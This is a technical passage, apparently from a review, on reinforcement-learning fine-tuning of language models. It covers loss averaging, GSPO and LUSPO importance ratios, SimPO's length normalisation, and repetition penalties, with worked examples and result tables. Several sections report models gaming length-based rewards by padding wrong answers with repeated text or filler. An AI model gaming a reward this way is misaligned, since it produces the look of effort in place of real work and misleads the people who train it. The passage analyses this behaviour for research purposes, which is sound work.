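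Huang and colleagues also conclude that token-mean suits the 7B model and sequence-mean the 1.7B model. Their explanation is that response lengths varied more in the 7B model, which hurts sequence-mean, while the difference in length between right and wrong responses was larger in the 1.7B model, which hurts token-mean. This is plausible, and the first half agrees with the findings of Nohara and colleagues. However, the scores only partly support the pattern, since token-mean had the higher peak score with both models on Polaris, and sequence-mean had the higher score at the last step with both on DAPO-17k.

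### Loops and unstable runs

The choice of average also affects repetition, because a response stuck in a loop is usually long and wrong. A loop begins at a particular token, after which the model assigns increasingly high probability to each repeat. Suppose a looping response in a group of four ends after 500 tokens. Under sequence-mean, the token that began the loop has a weight of 1/2,000. If the response instead runs to 10,000 tokens, the weight drops to 1/40,000. The longer a loop lasts, the less training discourages the token that began it. A constant divisor gives that token the same weight in both cases. Under DAPO's formula, a very long loop lowers the weight of every token in its group, including those in good responses.

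The repeated tokens also contribute to the gradient. If the model assigns probability 0.99 to a repeated token, the gradient on that token's logit is only 0.01 times the advantage. But over 10,000 such tokens, these gradients add up to 100 times the advantage, and because the contexts are so similar, they push the network's shared parameters in much the same direction. Weighting tokens equally therefore strongly discourages loops, but it also means a single bad response can dominate the update.

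Both kinds of averaging can make updates noisy when response lengths vary widely. If the gradients of separate tokens were independent and equally noisy, the two 100-token responses in the worked example would cause 85% of the noise under sequence-mean. With equal token weights, the 1,000-token response would cause 63% of it.

The effect on entropy is harder to predict. *DAPO* reports that entropy rose under sequence-mean and attributes this to long, low-quality responses that training did not penalise enough, but *EviRover* warns that entropy can rise under token-mean too. Lowering the probability of tokens the model was confident about raises entropy, and token-mean does more of this when failed responses are long.

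Both mechanisms are possible, and they call for opposite remedies. If entropy is rising, comparing the lengths of correct and wrong responses to the same prompts helps to tell which mechanism is responsible. DAPO's explanation fits if wrong responses keep getting longer under sequence-mean averaging. *EviRover*'s explanation fits only if training uses token-mean averaging and wrong responses are already much longer than correct ones.

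A run can also become unstable for reasons unrelated to the average, so a change in response length alone does not show that the loss average is at fault. In preliminary runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues generated responses to 512 prompts at a time and took 16 optimiser steps on them, as DAPO does. Responses became shorter and scores on MATH500 and AIME 2024 fell. With 64 prompts and a single step, length increased steadily and scores remained stable. In the failing run, the gap between the token probabilities computed by the generation software and those computed by the training software also grew.

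## Dividing a response's log-probability by its length

The loss averages in the previous section set the weight of each token's gradient. Other methods divide the log-probability of a whole response by its number of tokens, then use the result to compute an importance ratio or a score for comparing responses.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. None of these is positive, so longer responses tend to have more negative sums. Suppose a model gives every token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.7 and every token of a 400-token response a probability of 0.9.

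| Response | Log-probability | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −35.7 | −0.357 |
| 400 tokens | −42.1 | −0.105 |

The model is about 650 times as likely to write the short response, but it assigns a higher probability to each token of the long one. Dividing log-probability by length therefore ranks the long response higher.

### GSPO's importance ratio

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. It computes advantages as GRPO does, but replaces the separate importance ratio of each token with one ratio for the whole response. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, define it as

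$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log\rho_{i,t}\right)$$

The length-normalised ratio of a response is the geometric mean of its token ratios. If every token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.001, the raw ratio of the whole response is about 2.72 and the normalised ratio is 1.001. At 10,000 tokens, the raw ratio is about 22,000 and the normalised ratio is still 1.001.

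Zheng and colleagues argue that the correction should cover the whole response because the reward does. Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, give an example in which two responses share their opening tokens, but one reaches a right answer and the other a wrong one. If an update makes the right continuation more likely, the shared opening has a higher expected reward. Whole-response ratios reflect this by giving the right response more weight, but the token ratios of the opening are identical in both responses.

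The raw ratio varies too much to use directly. Mao and colleagues measured it on about 217,000 responses and found that the standard deviation of its logarithm was roughly $0.0304\sqrt T$ for responses of length $T$. Dividing the logarithm by $T$ reduces the standard deviation to roughly $0.0304/\sqrt T$.

| Length | Raw ratio, one standard deviation either side | Standard deviation of the normalised log-ratio |
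|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 to 1.36 | 0.0030 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 to 2.6 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 to 21 | 0.0003 |

At 10,000 tokens, one ordinary response could have over 400 times the weight of another.

The clipping limits have to shrink too, because limits of 0.8 and 1.2 would never affect a ratio that varies by 0.001. Zheng and colleagues set GSPO's limits at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. When GSPO clips a response, every token in it loses its gradient. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO did, yet learned more from the same amount of computation.

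### A filter more than a correction

GSPO hardly reweights the responses it keeps, because its ratios are so close to 1. If a 1,000-token response has become a hundred times less likely, the exact correction is 0.01, but the normalised ratio is 0.995. GSPO therefore uses the ratio mainly to choose which responses to drop. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) classifies the normalised ratio as a biased correction with lower variance than the exact one.

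*VESPO* (2026) objects that normalisation can give the same ratio to responses with very different raw ratios. With an average log-ratio of 0.0003 per token, responses of 100 and 10,000 tokens both get a normalised ratio of 1.0003, although their raw ratios are 1.03 and 20.

*Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) defends the geometric mean by arguing that its error is bounded when updates are small, but the bound depends on length. If every token ratio is 1.001, the exact ratio for a 20-token segment is 1.020 and the error is 0.019. Over 1,000 tokens the error is 1.7, so the defence works for short segments but not for long responses.

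VESPO instead keeps the raw ratio $W$ and uses the weight $W^{c_1}\exp(c_2(1-W))$ to reduce the effect of extreme values. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both 0.5, for example, the weight is 1 at $W=1$, 0.36 at $W=0.05$ and 0.0003 at $W=20$.

*ReSPO* (Chen, Ban and Hsieh, 2026) adds that a correct response should keep a substantial weight even when it has become unlikely, because the model is losing it. The paper's method had higher late-stage training scores than every clipped baseline in all six combinations of model and rollout reuse, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The paper claims that GSPO, too, gives such responses too little gradient. The example above suggests otherwise, because GSPO would give a response with a ratio of 0.995 nearly full weight.

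### Mixture-of-experts models

The main argument for GSPO is that it stabilises the training of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. Zheng and colleagues found that one update to the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base changed about 10% of the experts that the model used for the same response. These changes make token probabilities, and therefore GRPO's token ratios, jump for reasons that have little to do with the intended update.

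GRPO did not converge properly on this model without *Routing Replay*, which records the experts that the old policy used and forces the new policy to reuse them when computing the ratios. This requires extra memory and communication. GSPO trained stably without it and outperformed GRPO with Routing Replay on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and the Codeforces programming contests. Qwen used GSPO for its later Qwen3 models.

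This is because a response's overall likelihood changes less erratically than the likelihoods of single tokens. Averaging cancels most independent noise, but GSPO's limits are so tight that the rest still matters. If changed routing added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each token's log-ratio, the average over 1,000 tokens would still have a standard deviation of about 0.003, roughly eight times the upper limit. Many responses would then lose their gradient, but no single token could distort the update.

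Later work from the same team gives token ratios a better justification. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token ratio as $1+\delta_t$ and approximate the whole-response ratio as

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

Under this approximation, a token-level objective without division by length has the same gradient as the whole-response objective. For 1,000 tokens, the two sides of the approximation are 1.105 and 1.100 when $\delta_t=0.0001$, but 2.72 and 2.00 when $\delta_t=0.001$, so it is accurate only when the policies are very close.

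In their experiments on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, this token-level objective needed both clipping and Routing Replay when training took several steps per batch. With one step per batch, dividing each response's loss by its length kept training stable but lowered the scores. They did not test GSPO, which contains the same division (see the LUSPO discussion below).

Research on Routing Replay has also continued. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) attributes the instability mainly to routing differences between the generation and training software, and replays the routes from generation during training. *PR2* (2026) predicts how routing will change over the next few updates. GSPO is also still used, for example in *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training search agents.

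### Clipping limits that depend on length

A fixed limit on the normalised ratio clips short responses most, because their average log-ratio varies more. As a rough estimate from the spread that Mao and colleagues measured and GSPO's published upper limit, a response with a positive advantage would exceed the limit 45% of the time at 100 tokens, 34% at 1,000 and 9% at 10,000. A fixed limit on the raw ratio instead clips long responses most.

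FSPO keeps the raw ratio but lets its logarithm range over $\pm c\sqrt T$ for a response of $T$ tokens, which makes the clipping rate nearly independent of length. With $c=0.03$, the upper limit on the ratio is 1.35 for 100 tokens and 20 for 10,000.

The table shows average accuracy on MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at the last checkpoint, with one training seed per run.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
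|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.4 | 47.0 |
| Raw ratio, fixed limits | 28.4 | 46.1 |
| GSPO | 28.2 | 46.8 |
| FSPO | 29.2 | 49.0 |

With fixed limits on the raw ratio, responses eventually became extremely long and full of filler. Mao and colleagues suspect that clipping removed the long failed responses that would have discouraged this. Raising the fixed upper limit to 20 did not help, so more room for long responses cannot by itself explain FSPO's lead. GSPO did no better than GRPO on the 8B model, which is dense (it uses all its weights for every token).

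Token counts also matter within a response, because GSPO's average weights each action by its number of tokens. *OS-Helix* (2026) trains agents that both click on screen elements and write code. Suppose a 10-token click has a log-ratio of 0.1 per token and a 490-token program has a log-ratio of zero. GSPO's average is 0.002, but weighting the two actions equally gives 0.05. *OS-Helix* therefore sets the weight of each action explicitly.

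### LUSPO and the length bias in GSPO

GSPO's objective has no visible average over tokens, but one appears in the gradient. Without clipping, the gradient for one response is

$$\nabla_\theta(s_iA_i)=s_iA_i\,\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

GSPO has the same factor $1/T_i$ as sequence-mean loss, so it also favours short correct responses and long wrong ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that clipping whole responses makes this worse. When the clipping range extends further above 1 than below it, clipping removes more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, so the preference for short correct responses outweighs the preference for long wrong ones.

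The paper gives no counts of clipped responses to support this step. Mao and colleagues found that fixed clipping limits remove short correct responses more often than long ones, which works against the proposed shortening. Which effect is stronger depends on the lengths and outcomes in the batch.

The correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length:

$$J_{\text{LUSPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}T_i\,\min\big(s_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})A_i\big)\right]$$

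The length cancels in the gradient, so every token has weight $s_iA_i$. Apart from scale, this is the weighting of a constant-divisor loss, combined with GSPO's ratio and clipping.

The two text models were trained on DAPO's maths problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Accuracy is an average over four maths benchmarks for the 7B model and over AIME 2024 and 2025 for the 30B model.

| Model | GSPO, accuracy | LUSPO, accuracy | GSPO, tokens | LUSPO, tokens |
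|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 37.3 | 41.3 | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 68.0 | 80.0 | 6,757 | 11,014 |

The gains are large, but the answers are 1.5 to 1.6 times as long, so accuracy per token improved less or not at all. The text experiments also had no GRPO baseline, so they cannot show whether GSPO's ratio contributes anything once all tokens count equally.

Training runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, provide the clearest evidence of a length problem. In otherwise identical runs, responses grew under GRPO but shrank steadily under GSPO. LUSPO prevented the shrinkage. Averaged over six benchmarks, GRPO scored 44.0%, GSPO 43.6% and LUSPO 45.6%.

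One benchmark, LogicVista, accounts for 1.2 points of LUSPO's lead over GRPO. On DynaMath, LUSPO scored 24.6%, below GSPO's 25.9%, although the paper's results table lists a gain of 0.7 points. When the training set included DAPO's maths problems, responses grew longer under GSPO as well, but LUSPO still scored higher, at 45.9% against 43.6%.

### SimPO and preference pairs

Dividing by length is also used in offline preference training, where the data are fixed pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The policy generates no new responses during training, so there are no importance ratios to clip.

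The standard method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), scores a response by $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ and trains the policy to score the preferred response higher. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and use the average log-probability per token instead. If $\ell(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/|y|$ stands for this average, their loss is

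$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)]-\gamma\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred response should win. They recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5.

Suppose people prefer the 400-token response from the start of this section to the 100-token one. With $\beta=2$, the normalised scores are −0.21 and −0.71, so the preferred response leads by 0.50. Without division by length, it would trail by 13, and training would have to raise its probability greatly. Meng and colleagues argue that this trains a model to write long, poor text.

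They tested the idea on two versions of Mistral-7B, one they had fine-tuned from the base model and the other the publicly released Instruct model. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2, after a statistical correction for answer length.

| Method | From the base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |
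| SimPO without division by length | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Without the division, the models wrote long, repetitive answers. The rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 without it and 0.34 with it.

This shows that SimPO needs the division, but not that DPO does. DPO had a correlation of 0.59, yet its answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. DPO's reference model already removes much of the length effect. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every response scores zero whatever its length.

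A length effect can still develop later because DPO's log-ratios add up over tokens, as *SteadyThought* (2026) points out. If every token becomes 1% more likely than under the reference, a 100-token response scores about $1.0\beta$ and a 400-token response about $4.0\beta$. *RainbowPO* (2024) tested dividing by length within DPO and found shorter answers at every $\beta$ it tried. This is more direct evidence that the division reduces verbosity than the comparison of SimPO with DPO, because those two methods also differ in the reference model and the margin.

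Dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%, but also removed the explicit limit on how far the policy can move. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with well-tuned settings, which they attribute partly to a low learning rate and varied data. They acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

Çağatan and Akgün derived SimPO from maximum-entropy RLHF by setting the entropy coefficient to $\alpha=\beta/|y|$. They cancel a normalising constant while $\alpha$ is the same for both responses and only then make it depend on length, which is not strictly valid. Starting with a length-dependent coefficient gives nearly the same result:

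$$R(y_w)-R(y_l)=\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\big(\log\pi^*(y_w\mid x)+1\big)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\big(\log\pi^*(y_l\mid x)+1\big)$$

The extra term, $\beta/|y_w|-\beta/|y_l|$, is only −0.015 in the example, so the link to an entropy bonus holds closely, apart from the margin.

The same kind of bonus failed to prevent overoptimisation when they trained on fresh rollouts. They suggest that SimPO avoids this because its data are fixed and its margin partly replaces the reference model. In a DPO run on Pythia 1B, the reference model's contribution to the comparison stayed within a narrow range, much like a constant margin. Some risk remains even with fixed data. With high learning rates and large margins, they saw the likelihood of the training responses fall extremely far, which suggests that probability was moving to text outside the dataset.

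## Repetition penalties in the reward

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, deliberately designed a reward that favoured long wrong answers, which sequence-mean averaging does unintentionally. Their model learned to increase its reward by repeating itself, so they added a reward-side repetition penalty. This penalty lowers the reward for repeated text during training, whereas the penalties in the next section change next-token scores while the model writes. Several later projects adopted the reward-side penalty, with results ranging from preventing a complete collapse to losing eight or nine points of accuracy.

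### A reward that paid for padding

Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long solutions from a Qwen reasoning model, then trained it with PPO on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with a limit of 14,336 tokens per response. At first the only reward was 1 for a correct answer. Responses grew longer until many hit the limit, and training accuracy eventually fell almost to zero. The same happened with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

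To control the growth, they made the reward depend on length. Short correct answers earn more than long correct ones, so the model has a reason to be brief when it can solve the problem. Long wrong answers lose less than short wrong ones, so it has a reason to keep thinking when it can't. The *cosine reward* moves smoothly between two values as the length $L$ goes from zero to the limit $L_{\max}$:

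$$r(L)=r_{\text{end}}+\frac{r_{\text{start}}-r_{\text{end}}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $r_{\text{start}}$ is the reward at length zero and $r_{\text{end}}$ is the reward just below the limit. (The formula in the paper's appendix swaps the two by mistake.) As length increases, the reward falls from 2 to 1 for correct answers and rises from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. A response that reaches the limit gets −10.

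| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just below 14,336 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The cosine reward made response length and training accuracy much steadier, and benchmark scores improved. But it depends only on the number of tokens, so extending a wrong answer from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens raises its reward by 7.1, whether the extra tokens contain new reasoning or repeat earlier text. With enough training, the Llama model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating text. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

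The problem was worst when training accuracy was low. Most answers are then wrong, so the reward mainly encourages longer answers, and a stronger repetition penalty is needed to offset this.

### Finding the repeated tokens

The algorithm reads a response from left to right and stores each n-gram (a run of $N$ consecutive tokens). If an n-gram is already stored, the algorithm penalises all $N$ of its tokens. For the sequence "a b c a b c d" and $N=3$, the steps are:

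| Starting position | 3-gram | Already stored? | Penalised positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c | no | – |
| 2 | b c a | no | – |
| 3 | c a b | no | – |
| 4 | a b c | yes | 4, 5, 6 |
| 5 | b c d | no | – |

The penalty applies to the three tokens of the second "a b c", but not to the first copy or the final "d". When two repeated n-grams overlap, the tokens they share receive the penalty only once.

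Yeo and colleagues used $N=40$ and a penalty of 0.05 per token. With such long n-grams, the algorithm detects a short loop only after several repetitions. A 10-token phrase can occur four times in a row without penalty. The fifth copy completes the first repeated 40-gram, and all 40 of its tokens are penalised at once. The total penalty is 2, equal to the highest possible reward for a correct answer.

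As loops get longer, the penalty soon becomes much larger than every other part of the reward. A response with 1,000 repeated tokens receives a total penalty of 50, compared with a reward of 1 to 2 for a correct answer.

### How far back the penalty reaches

PPO evaluates each token by its *return*, the sum of the rewards from that token onward. Without discounting, a loop of 1,000 repeated tokens therefore takes 50 off the return of every token before it, including sound reasoning from thousands of tokens earlier. PPO subtracts the return predicted by the value network, but the network can't reliably predict a loop, so much of the 50 remains as noise in the advantages of those earlier tokens.

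A *discount factor* $\gamma$ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward that comes $l$ tokens later counts only $\gamma^l$ times its value. Yeo and colleagues gave the answer reward and the repetition penalty separate discount factors, $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_p$:

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\left(\gamma_c^{\,l}\,r^{\text{answer}}_{t+l}+\gamma_p^{\,l}\,r^{\text{repeat}}_{t+l}\right)-V(s_t)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the value network's estimate. With $\gamma_p=0.99$, even an endless loop cannot take more than $0.05/(1-0.99)=5$ off the return of any token. The table shows the deduction for a loop with 1,000 repeated tokens.

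| Token | $\gamma_p=1$ | $\gamma_p=0.999$ | $\gamma_p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens before the first repeated token | 50 | 19.2 | 0.03 |
| 100 tokens before it | 50 | 28.6 | 1.8 |
| First repeated token | 50 | 31.6 | 5.0 |
| Halfway through the repeated tokens | 25 | 19.7 | 5.0 |

A factor of 0.99 confines the penalty almost entirely to the loop and the hundred or so tokens before it. Yeo and colleagues expected this to work best because it targets the tokens that caused the repetition more precisely. They trained the Llama model with six combinations of the two factors and tested it on two maths benchmarks, on TheoremQA (science and engineering questions that require a theorem) and on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

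| $\gamma_c$ (answer) | $\gamma_p$ (repetition) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

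The results only partly support the idea that a more local penalty is better. With an undiscounted answer reward, a repetition discount of 0.999 beat 0.99 on all four benchmarks. It also beat no discount on three of them, and on the fourth, AIME, it got about two fewer answers right out of 480. But 0.99, which Yeo and colleagues used in most of their other experiments, did worse than no discount on every benchmark except MATH500.

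The cap of 5 may be part of the reason. A wrong answer of 3,584 tokens can gain up to 8.5 in reward by continuing almost to the length limit. At the token where a loop begins, the discounted penalty removes only 5 of this, so a long loop still brings a net gain. New text of the same length brings a larger one, so the penalty does favour new text over copies. With the stronger deduction at 0.999, however, long loops no longer bring a net gain.

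Discounting the answer reward was clearly harmful. With $\gamma_c=0.999$, a step 5,000 tokens before the answer receives only 0.7% of the answer reward, so early steps that make a correct answer possible get almost no credit. The models in these runs used "alternatively" more often and quickly abandoned approaches that did not lead straight to an answer.

Yeo and colleagues also compared training with and without the repetition penalty. With the penalty, the model scored higher on the benchmarks and gave shorter answers. They report that penalising the repeated tokens worked better than deducting a single amount from the whole response's reward.

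### Penalties on a whole response

Projects that use GRPO usually turn repetition into a single number for the whole response and subtract it from the reward. Before computing the advantages, *MiroMind-M1* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the share of the response that lies inside a repeating loop. If a loop runs to the end of the response, it therefore gets a larger penalty the earlier it starts. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, a loop that starts at token 2,000 and continues to the limit gives a share of 0.875, compared with 0.125 for one that starts at token 14,000.

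Suppose that four of eight responses are correct, three are wrong without looping, and one is wrong with a loop share of 0.875. Without the penalty, every wrong response has an advantage of −1. With it, the advantage is −1.90 for the looping response, −0.59 for the other wrong ones, and +0.92 for the correct ones. Training now discourages the looping response more strongly than the other wrong ones.

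Li and colleagues trained without a KL penalty and used a repetition penalty to stop the policy from drifting into repetitive text. As evidence, they plot a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME scores during training, which are steadier with the repetition penalty than without it. Their 32-billion-parameter model also wrote shorter answers than Skywork's comparable 32B model. They credit this to the combination of the repetition penalty, a better answer checker and a gradual increase in the length limit, so the penalty's contribution is unclear.

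The penalty compares a response only with itself, although they describe it as a way to promote varied outputs. Eight nearly identical answers to the same question have a loop share of zero if none of them repeats a passage, so the penalty cannot prevent the loss of alternative solutions.

The penalty also has no effect on some of the questions where loops are most likely, because the MiroMind-M1 algorithm discards any group in which all responses are wrong. If a question is so hard that every attempt ends in a loop, the algorithm discards the whole group, even though the share of looping text might differ widely between responses.

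A penalty based on the share of repeated tokens also shrinks as the response gets longer. A loop of 2,000 tokens makes up half of a 4,000-token response but a tenth of a 20,000-token one, so its penalty is five times smaller in the longer response. Under Yeo and colleagues' algorithm, the total penalty would be practically the same in both. Because the whole response shares one advantage, the sound reasoning before a loop receives the same −1.90 as the loop.

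The *Gazal-R1* team combined the cosine reward with a different repetition measure when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions. An earlier run with a plain penalty on overlong answers had cut the average response from 1,428 tokens to 245 before it recovered to 465, and some of these short answers were poorly written. The cosine reward let answers lengthen gradually. To keep the model from filling them with copies, the team divided each response into words and compared the number of different 3-grams with the total:

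$$\text{repetition}=1-\frac{\text{number of different 3-grams}}{\text{total number of 3-grams}}$$

For "a b c a b c d" this gives $1-4/5=0.2$. A response loses reward only if its value exceeds a threshold. Unlike the MiroMind-M1 measure, this one also counts phrases that recur at scattered points in a response.

The share of repeated 3-grams rises with length even in good text. As a rough model, suppose a writer draws from 5,000 equally common 3-grams. About 5% would be repeats in a text of 500 3-grams, and about 37% in a text of 5,000. A threshold that suits short answers will therefore penalise ordinary long ones.

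The penalty did not prevent the model's output from getting worse late in training. Around step 526, the model put double asterisks around nearly every word and added meaningless filler, though it later recovered. The repetition reward dipped during this period, so it reflected some of the damage, but it is poorly suited to such text. When a program splits text at spaces, it treats a word with asterisks as different from the same word without them, so one three-word phrase can appear in eight versions that all count as new. The team didn't train a version without the penalty, so their results don't measure how much the penalty helped.

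### Llama's collapse without a penalty

The strongest evidence for a repetition penalty comes from AdaThink-Med, a method that teaches a model to answer easy medical questions briefly and to reason at length about hard ones. Rui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Inference-Time Compute for Medical Reasoning via Uncertainty Quantification*, first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary GRPO for 300 steps. They then added a length reward for another 200. For a wrong answer of length $L$ to a hard question, it is

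$$R_{\text{len}}=\min\left(1,\ \rho\,\frac{L}{\bar L_{\text{hard}}}-1\right)$$

where $\bar L_{\text{hard}}$ is a running average of the length of answers to hard questions. The factor $\rho$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and is higher when the model's predictions are more certain. With an average of 400 tokens and $\rho=0.75$, a wrong answer of 400 tokens gets −0.25, and one of 1,024 tokens gets 0.92. The total reward includes half of this amount.

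Rui and colleagues rewarded long wrong answers because, when they tried two published length rewards that only encouraged brevity, answer length and accuracy collapsed and the models stopped following instructions. But with length rewarded, Llama began to fill its wrong answers with repeated text, so they added Yeo and colleagues' n-gram penalty. The table shows averages over six medical benchmarks.

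| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 56.72% | 410 |
| Length reward without repetition penalty | 13.26% | 1,024 |
| Length reward with repetition penalty | 55.59% | 64 |

Without the penalty, the average length equaled the maximum, so the limit cut off practically every response. With the penalty, the model scored only 1.1 points lower than ordinary GRPO and used less than a sixth of the tokens.

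Three features of this reward probably made the collapse so complete. When all eight responses to a hard question are wrong, they differ mainly in length, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns even small differences in the length reward into full-sized advantages. The running average also rises as responses grow, so an answer must be even longer to earn the same reward. Finally, repetition raises $\rho$, because Rui and colleagues measure certainty from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, and a long loop adds so many predictable tokens that this 20% has to include less uncertain ones.

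The 42-point difference shows that the penalty kept this particular reward from wrecking the model. It doesn't measure what a penalty would add to a run that was already stable. Once training has shortened answers to an average of 64 tokens, they have little room for a repeated 40-gram, so the penalty would rarely apply.

Qwen2.5-7B did not need the penalty. With the same length reward and no deduction for repetition, it scored 54.99% with 106 tokens per answer, compared with 54.74% and 497 tokens under ordinary GRPO. Rui and colleagues do not explain why the two models differed. Qwen may have rarely produced loops to begin with. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the samples, so it cannot reinforce repetitive padding in a model that never produces it.

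### Lost accuracy in HAPO

*HAPO* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2025) also encourages shorter answers, but its reward gives no advantage to long wrong ones. For each training problem, it stores the length of the shortest correct answer so far. A correct answer earns a bonus if it is shorter than the stored length and loses reward if it is longer. A wrong answer loses reward only if it is longer. The total reward is between 0.3 and 2 for a correct answer and between −1 and 0 for a wrong one, so correct answers always score higher.

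In one experiment, Huang and colleagues subtracted a repetition penalty from the reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The penalty was the number of tokens in repeated 3-grams divided by the length of the response, with a weight of 1.

| Benchmark | HAPO, accuracy | With penalty, accuracy | HAPO, tokens | With penalty, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.08% | 73.57% | 661 | 404 |
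| MATH500 | 81.05% | 73.05% | 2,978 | 2,782 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.56% | 17.71% | 8,171 | 6,996 |

Accuracy fell by about 5, 8 and 9 percentage points, while the average number of tokens fell by only 14%. Part of the loss could be due to chance, because each setting had one training run and other small changes to the reward moved average accuracy by about three points. But the average drop was 7.5 points, which is harder to attribute to chance alone.

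Huang and colleagues suspect that the penalty was too strong, and their reward formula supports this. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 0.3 because it is twice as long as the record, and 45% of its tokens lie in repeated 3-grams. The penalty lowers its reward to −0.15. A short wrong answer with 10% repetition gets −0.10, so it scores higher than the correct one, which the original reward was designed to prevent. Any weight below 0.3 would keep correct answers ahead, because the deduction would always be smaller than the gap between correct and wrong answers in the original reward.

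HAPO made this problem worse by sampling only two responses per question. With two responses, GRPO's formula gives the higher-scoring one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference in reward. In the example, training would push towards the wrong answer as strongly as if it had scored much higher. If both answers are correct and equally long, a difference of one percentage point in repeated 3-grams also produces advantages of +1 and −1. A lower penalty weight would keep wrong answers from outscoring correct ones, but it wouldn't reduce the advantages when two correct answers differ only slightly in repetition.

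The contrast with AdaThink-Med is less surprising than it looks, because the Llama model had a strong incentive to pad and was already doing so, whereas HAPO's reward gave its model no reason to repeat text. The penalty in HAPO therefore had little padding to remove and mostly penalised legitimate text.

### Why short n-grams punish restatement

Mathematical writing repeats itself for good reasons. Consider this short solution:

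"x + 1 = 3, so x = 2. Check: x + 1 = 2 + 1 = 3."

If each word, number, symbol and punctuation mark is one token, the solution has 23 tokens. Yeo and colleagues' algorithm with $N=3$ would penalise eight of them, or 35%, all in the check. The check repeats "x + 1", "+ 1 =" and "1 = 3" because checking an equation requires writing it again. At HAPO's weight of 1, the penalty would be 0.35 if only the later copies count, and more if the first copies count too. With $N=40$, there would be no penalty.

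The policy can avoid this penalty by leaving out the check, the restatement of the problem, or intermediate lines in which one side of an equation stays the same. These omissions shorten the answer but make errors more likely. In HAPO, AIME answers were by far the longest and lost the largest share of their accuracy, which fits this explanation, although the experiment did not record which parts of the answers disappeared.

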